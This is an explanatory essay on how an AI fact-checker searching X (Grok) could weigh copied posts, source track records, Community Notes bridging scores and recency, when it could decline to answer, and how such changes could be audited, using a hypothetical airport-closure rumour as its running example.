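Suppose ten viral posts say that Northport airport has closed, all copied from one post by an account that is right 55% of the time. The local reporter, who is right 85% of the time, denies the claim. Before reading any posts, the model assigns the claim a 50% probability of being true.

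Log-odds make this evidence easy to add up. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% is zero and anything above it is positive. An independent source that is right with probability r adds ln(r / (1 − r)) when it affirms a claim and subtracts the same amount when it denies it. If the source is equally reliable on true and false claims, this amount is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio introduced earlier. It is 0.201 for each viral post and 1.735 for the reporter.

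Counted as ten sources: 10 × 0.201 − 1.735 = 0.27, a 57% chance that the airport has closed

Counted as one source: 0.201 − 1.735 = −1.53, an 18% chance

The answer also depends on how reliable the reporter is, and on whether Grok retrieves his post at all:

| How the ten copies count | Reporter right 85% of the time | Reporter right 60% of the time | Reporter's post not retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
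| As ten sources | 57% | 83% | 88% |
| As one source | 18% | 45% | 55% |

If the reporter is right only 60% of the time, his denial subtracts just 0.405. Grouping the copies then lowers the model's probability that the airport has closed from fairly high to close to even, which is reasonable when two weak sources disagree.

The last column matters because, by Grok's own description, a keyword search returns ten posts by default. The ten copies could fill that list and leave out the reporter's denial. Grouping the copies after the search would make the model less confident, but the denial would still be missing. The search tool therefore has to group copies before it cuts the list to ten.

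Some copies are easy to find, because reposts and quotes link to the original and pasted text matches word for word. For the rest, shared mistakes are a good clue. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, studied how 877 online bookstores listed authors for 1,263 books. Two stores that list the right author may each have looked at the cover, but two that list the same wrong author have probably copied. Likewise, if several posts say the explosion was in Terminal 5 when Northport has only two terminals, they probably share an origin.

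Their program estimates which stores copied from others, which author list is right and how accurate each store is, repeating the three steps because each depends on the others. It then multiplies each store's vote by the probability that it supplied the information independently. The researchers initially assumed that a copier copies 80% of its data. If the program were certain that all ten airport posts had copied from one another, the first would count as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on. The ten together would count as 1.25 votes, and the chance that the airport has closed would still be about 18%.

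On 100 books whose covers the researchers checked, a simple majority vote among stores found the right authors 71% of the time. This rose to 79% when the method allowed for each store's accuracy, 83% when it allowed for copying, and 87% when it allowed for both. A vote among only the stores that others copied most was right 58% of the time, so being copied often was a poor sign of accuracy there too.

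X offers much less data per source. The bookstore program needs many overlapping listings to detect copying, while a passenger may post about an airport only once. The copied source may also be outside X. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes cases where several sources copy the same one, or where a copy passes through a chain of sources. Ten posts on X might all come from a Telegram message that X's search can't find.

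The main objection is that grouping can discard real evidence. Ten passengers who independently write "Northport is open" will look like copies. If each is right 60% of the time, their posts together justify 98% confidence that the airport is open, but merging them into one post reduces that to 60%. Someone running fake accounts could also have a language model reword the rumour ten ways so the copies look independent.

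Training can make the model itself less sensitive to repetition. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% through fine-tuning, and the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between types of source. But those preferences include one for accounts with more followers, so this training wouldn't remove the influence of popularity.

### Source track record

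A source's track record is the share of its past checkable claims that proved accurate. The reporter's 85% in the example would come from such a record. Building one for every account takes a lot of work, so some systems use the type of source instead.

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed reliability score. They chose the scores by judgement, giving 0.95 to peer-reviewed research, 0.75 to established news, 0.40 to user-generated content and 0.35 to unknown sources. In a test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Although every deliberately misleading document had a low-scoring label, the average number of them in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and on two queries the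 number rose.

These scores would do little to help with the airport claim, because the rumour and the reporter's post are both user-generated, so both get 0.40 and their order stays the same. The scores would mainly move posts by ordinary people below news articles. An article with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.375 and rank just above an eyewitness post with a similarity of 0.9, which would score 0.36, even though in the first minutes of an emergency the article might be from the previous year.

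Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimated a record for each source without human fact-checkers. Their method works as follows:

1. Turn claims from the sources into questions, and answer each question separately from each source's documents.
2. Take a vote on each question, with all sources counting equally at first.
3. Score each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, leaving out questions it has no information on.
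4. Repeat the vote with these scores as weights until they settle.

In one example, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and one gave November 2017. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018. The method correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated the lone source's reliability at 0.89 and the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

Hwang and colleagues' most relevant test used an X account that shares breaking news. Of its 244 posts from 1 to 13 January 2025, 73.8% were true. Using Google News as evidence, the method estimated that 66.0% were true, which is fairly close. It judged 79.5% of the individual posts correctly, only 5.7 percentage points better than calling every post true. They attribute the weaker result to the shortage of other sources on recent events, and Grok has the same problem with breaking news.

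The method also starts by judging claims by how many sources agree on them. If most sources repeat the same falsehood, it wins the first vote and they are all rated more reliable. Dong and colleagues warn of this problem in their system, so they start checking for copying in the first round. Weighting X accounts by their track records would require the same check.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) keeps scores current in another way, by updating them from users' feedback on answers. On X, this could let popularity affect the weighting again. If people who believe a rumour approve of answers that confirm it, the accounts that spread it will get better scores.

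Even with a perfect scoring method, an eyewitness who has never posted a checkable claim has no record. One solution is to start every account at a modest score and let evidence move it. Suppose each account starts with the equivalent of six right claims out of ten:

| Source | Past claims that proved right | Estimated reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New eyewitness | None checked | 60% |
| Local reporter | 17 of 20 | 77% |
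| Large news outlet | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |

This is statistically sensible, because 17 right out of 20 could be partly luck, but it also favours established sources. The reporter loses eight points for having a short record, and the eyewitness stays at 60% even if she is standing inside the terminal. A track record measures how often a source has been right in general, while the best evidence about a closed airport may be a clear photo of today's departures board. Grok should therefore use the record alongside what the post contains, and it should give a reporter's record on his own city little weight when he posts about vaccines.

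### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes scores a note by bridging, which means that approval counts for more when it comes from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model under the system's original name. It predicts how each user will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

Predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

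Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i(user) is how lenient a particular rater is. The f numbers represent viewpoints, which the program infers from past ratings without asking anyone about politics. If a rater and a note have f numbers with the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. The note's score is i(note), the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain.

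The program looks for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

Sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i(user)² + i(note)² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f(user)² + f(note)²)

The penalties do much of the work. The penalty on i is five times the penalty on f, so the program explains ratings by viewpoint whenever it can. For a simple illustration, suppose the program already knows the raters. They have viewpoints of +1 or −1, and μ and leniency together come to 0.5 for all of them. Three notes with ten ratings each would then score:

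| Ratings | Viewpoint of the note | Score of the note | Rated helpful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten helpful, all from one side | 0.42 | 0.08 | No |
| Five helpful from one side, five unhelpful from the other | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| Ten helpful, five from each side | 0.00 | 0.49 | Yes |

In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 for X to show it, and a score of −0.08 or lower marked it as unhelpful. The program ran twice, and between runs it removed raters whose early ratings had matched the outcome less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many poor notes.

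Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this model with a rule that accepted any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. The company used that survey to choose the model, so the 41% may be partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the figure for the model's notes was 26%.

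These results show that the notes changed people's minds in the intended direction. They don't measure how often the notes are right, and people who disagree about politics can still make the same factual mistake, for example about an airport.

X could give Grok any Community Notes on the posts it retrieves, along with the notes' bridging scores. X could also try to calculate bridging scores for the posts themselves from who liked them, but these would be much less reliable, because X has no public count of dislikes and a joke that both sides enjoy would score very well.

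Notes are also too slow and too rare to rely on alone. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of questioned posts had a displayed note. Of those notes, 82.7% appeared within a day of the first request to Grok, which is quick for volunteers but can still be too late for someone who needs an answer within hours. The problem is worst for small claims, whose notes may get few ratings. Li and Bakker point out that the penalty pulls every score toward zero with the same force, so a note with few ratings has trouble reaching the threshold.

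Another limit is that X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren found this restriction in the scoring code, where both rules that promote notes for display skip them. Users had written 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts in the sample. Of the ratings these notes received, 60.6% were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading.

If Grok receives only displayed notes, it gets only evidence against posts. The lack of a note is almost no evidence that a post is true. In Wack and Warren's data, 98.4% of the posts that Grok judged true had no displayed note, but so did 93.0% of those it judged false, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Even this figure is uncertain, because Grok may have read some of the notes before giving its verdicts. X could help by passing confirming notes to Grok with their ratings, even if it continued to hide them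 from readers.

### AI-written notes in a live test

Li and Bakker's field evaluation shows how people with different views rate an AI system's fact-checks. From November 2025 to January 2026, the system reviewed posts that X users had flagged. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. A different model, GPT-5-mini, then decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts.

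On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. When the researchers divided raters into three groups, their estimates imply an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%), possibly because the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

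Raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for their sources and neutral language. But in their less favourable ratings, they tagged both as incorrect at similar rates (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes). The AI notes' advantage thus seems to come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy. Raters were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the system had taken a joke literally.

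The study shows that a system that searches X can write verdicts that people on different sides accept, which is encouraging for Grok. It didn't compare ways of weighting posts, so it can't show which part of the design helped. The AI notes cited X in 4.2% of cases, compared with 18.7% for the human notes, but posts that the system read and didn't cite could still have influenced it.

### Recency that depends on the claim

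Since newer posts are better evidence for some claims than for others, Grok could decide what kind of claim it is checking before it chooses between Top and Latest:

| Type of claim | Example | How age should count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state that can change | "The airport is closed" | Prefer the newest post by someone in a position to know |
| A running total | "The explosion killed 31 people" | Prefer the newest official figure |
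| A past event | "There was an explosion at 9 a.m." | Give age no weight of its own, but look for later corrections |
| The origin of a photo or video | "This video shows Northport today" | Look for the oldest copy |
| A settled fact | "The airport opened in 1962" | Give age no weight |

When the fact being checked can change, such as whether an airport is closed, a post could lose weight as it gets older. If the weight halved every hour, the reporter's denial would fall from 1.735 when he posts it to 0.43 two hours later. His post would then be only 61% reliable on whether the airport is currently closed, down from 85% when he posted it.

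The halving time here is a guess. xAI would have to estimate it from past events, and it would differ between claims about airports and claims about death tolls. Many posts also contain more than one type of claim. "Northport airport closed after explosion" describes a past event (the explosion) and a present state (the closure), so the model would have to check them separately. If it misclassified a claim about old footage as one about a changing state, it would search for new posts and miss the original video.

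### Declining to answer

Sometimes Grok should say that nobody can tell yet whether a claim is true. For example, if a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining to give a verdict does neither, Grok should give one only when it is at least 80% sure. At 80%, the expected good (80% × 1) equals the expected harm (20% × 4).

When this rule is applied to the eleven posts, grouping the copies changes the model's answer. With the more reliable reporter, a model that counts the copies separately puts the probability that the rumour is true at 57% and declines to answer, while one that groups them puts it at 18% and correctly answers "false", in line with the better source. With the less reliable reporter, the first model puts it at 83% and answers "true", while the second puts it at 45% and declines to answer.

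Language models don't reliably decline to answer on their own. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as an option. The models had no good way to settle the disagreement, but most of them still gave an answer in most cases. OLMo-2 32B gave the "Can't be answered" option an average probability of 0.2%, and Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%.

Adding a separate step to decide whether to judge a post at all may help. Li and Bakker's system skipped 6.9% of posts because it had too little evidence, and another 29.0% because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok declined to judge 2.1% of posts and gave a mixed answer on 20.0%. The two sets of posts are too different for a direct comparison, but 2.1% looks low for a bot that people often consult before the facts are known.

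Declining to give a verdict can leave a dangerous rumour unanswered just when people need help. When Grok declines, it should therefore still report what it found: "One post claims a closure and nine others copy it. A reporter at the terminal says flights are running. I found no statement from the airport." This would help readers more than a bare refusal or a confident mistake.

### Who can make each change

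X, xAI, outside developers and ordinary users control different parts of the process:

| Who | What they can change | What they can't change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Which posts become candidates, how Top ranks them, whether search groups copies, and which notes Grok can read | How the model weighs what it receives |
| xAI | The default order, the number of posts, whether counts and badges reach the model, the prompt and the training | Which posts X's index leaves out, unless X cooperates |
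| A developer | Permitted or blocked accounts, dates, rounds of searching, and the instructions | X's ranking, or the behaviour of @grok |
| A user | The question | The search tool and the prompt |

xAI could make some of the most useful changes quickly. It could have the tool fetch 50 posts, group the copies, and give the model ten groups with a note on how many posts each contains. It could also remove like counts and badges from the results, though that would address only the cue effect. A prompt could tell the model to run one search for posts that affirm a claim and another for posts that deny it.

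Developers have blunter tools, which xAI says can restrict a search to up to 20 accounts or exclude up to 20, but not both in one request. A developer checking airport rumours could allow only the airport, the aviation authority and some reporters. That would keep out most rumours, but also every unknown eyewitness. Excluding 20 accounts would do much less, since it would cover roughly one of the two propaganda groups that ISD described.

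The filters also have gaps. A blocked account's reply can still reach the model through a thread fetch, and the date filter accepts only whole days, so it can't separate a 9 a.m. post from a noon post on the same day.

A user can ask Grok which posts it relied on, who posted the claim first, and whether anyone at the scene disagrees. These questions may prompt a better search, and Grok's replies give the user links to open, but they don't prove what influenced the first answer.

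### Costs and new targets

Better weighting takes longer to compute. In the bookstore study, a simple vote took 0.2 seconds, while the version that accounted for copying and accuracy took 186 seconds. Faster computers would shorten that, but X has far more accounts than the study's 877 bookstores. Hwang and colleagues consulted only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. X could also group copies and update track records in the background, so that Grok wouldn't have to do it while a user waits.

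Larger searches also cost more. xAI charges developers $5 for every 1,000 posts fetched, so retrieving 100 posts for a check costs 50 cents and retrieving ten costs five cents, before the cost of running the model. Over a million checks, that would be $500,000 compared with $50,000.

Another drawback of the shortcut that Hwang and colleagues use is that it leaves out most sources. Four reliable sources are enough for questions about old television series, but in a local emergency the only person who knows the answer may be ranked 600th.

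Someone would also have to decide which past claims were true before any account could be given a track record. If xAI did this, it would be scoring journalists who report on it, politicians who regulate it, and its own founder, who posts often on X. Outside fact-checkers would reduce that conflict of interest, but many users distrust them. Publishing the claims behind each score and allowing appeals would at least let people challenge specific errors.

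People will also try to game whatever replaces likes. A new account could post 200 accurate football scores, reach an estimated reliability of 98% under the scheme above, and then use that reputation to spread one false report of an attack. Counting only claims that people disputed at the time would make this harder. Hwang and colleagues warn that someone could also hack a trusted account, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon note that an attacker could label a misleading document as coming from a reliable source.

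People have already organised campaigns to sway ratings in a bridging system. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other raters might have turned against the note anyway. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

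People could also exploit a rule that tells Grok when to decline to give a verdict. Someone who can't persuade Grok that a true report is false might post enough plausible denials to make it answer "unverified". Grouping copies would help, provided the denials look like copies.

### Deciding whether a change is good enough

Before xAI adopts a new weighting, it or an outside auditor should compare it with the current one on the same claims, using saved posts from breaking stories as described earlier. Whoever runs the comparison should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

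| Criterion | What to measure | A reasonable requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of true or false verdicts that are right, separately for true and false claims | Better overall, and no worse on either kind |
| Calibration | How often claims rated, say, 80–90% likely prove true | Close to the stated range |
| Share declined | Refusals, split by whether good evidence was available | More refusals only where evidence was thin |
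| Small accounts | Verdicts when the best evidence comes from an account with few followers | Fewer missed witnesses, without more false rumours accepted |
| Political sides | Wrong "true" and wrong "false" verdicts for each side's posts | Similar error rates on both sides |

Accuracy and refusals have to be judged together, because a system can look more accurate by declining hard questions. Suppose the current Grok answers 1,000 claims and gets 800 right. A new version declines 300 of them and gets 630 of the other 700 right, so its accuracy on the claims it answers rises from 80% to 90%. If its verdicts on those 700 haven't changed, it has avoided 130 errors but lost 170 correct answers. That is an improvement if an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if the two matter equally.

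The rule for declining depends on calibration. If only 65% of the claims that the model rates at 85% are true, an 80% threshold will let through many verdicts that Grok should have withheld.

To test how a weighting treats small accounts, the auditor needs one set of claims where an obscure witness is right and the viral posts are wrong, and another where the obscure account is wrong. A weighting that simply trusted obscure accounts more would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

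The auditor should judge political fairness by comparing how often Grok wrongly rejects true posts and wrongly accepts false ones on each side, not by whether both sides get the same number of "false" verdicts. If 60% of the questioned posts from one side are false and 40% from the other, an accurate bot will produce unequal totals. The comparison takes a fairly large sample, because even with 400 claims per side and accuracy around 80%, a gap of up to about 5.5 percentage points could easily be chance.
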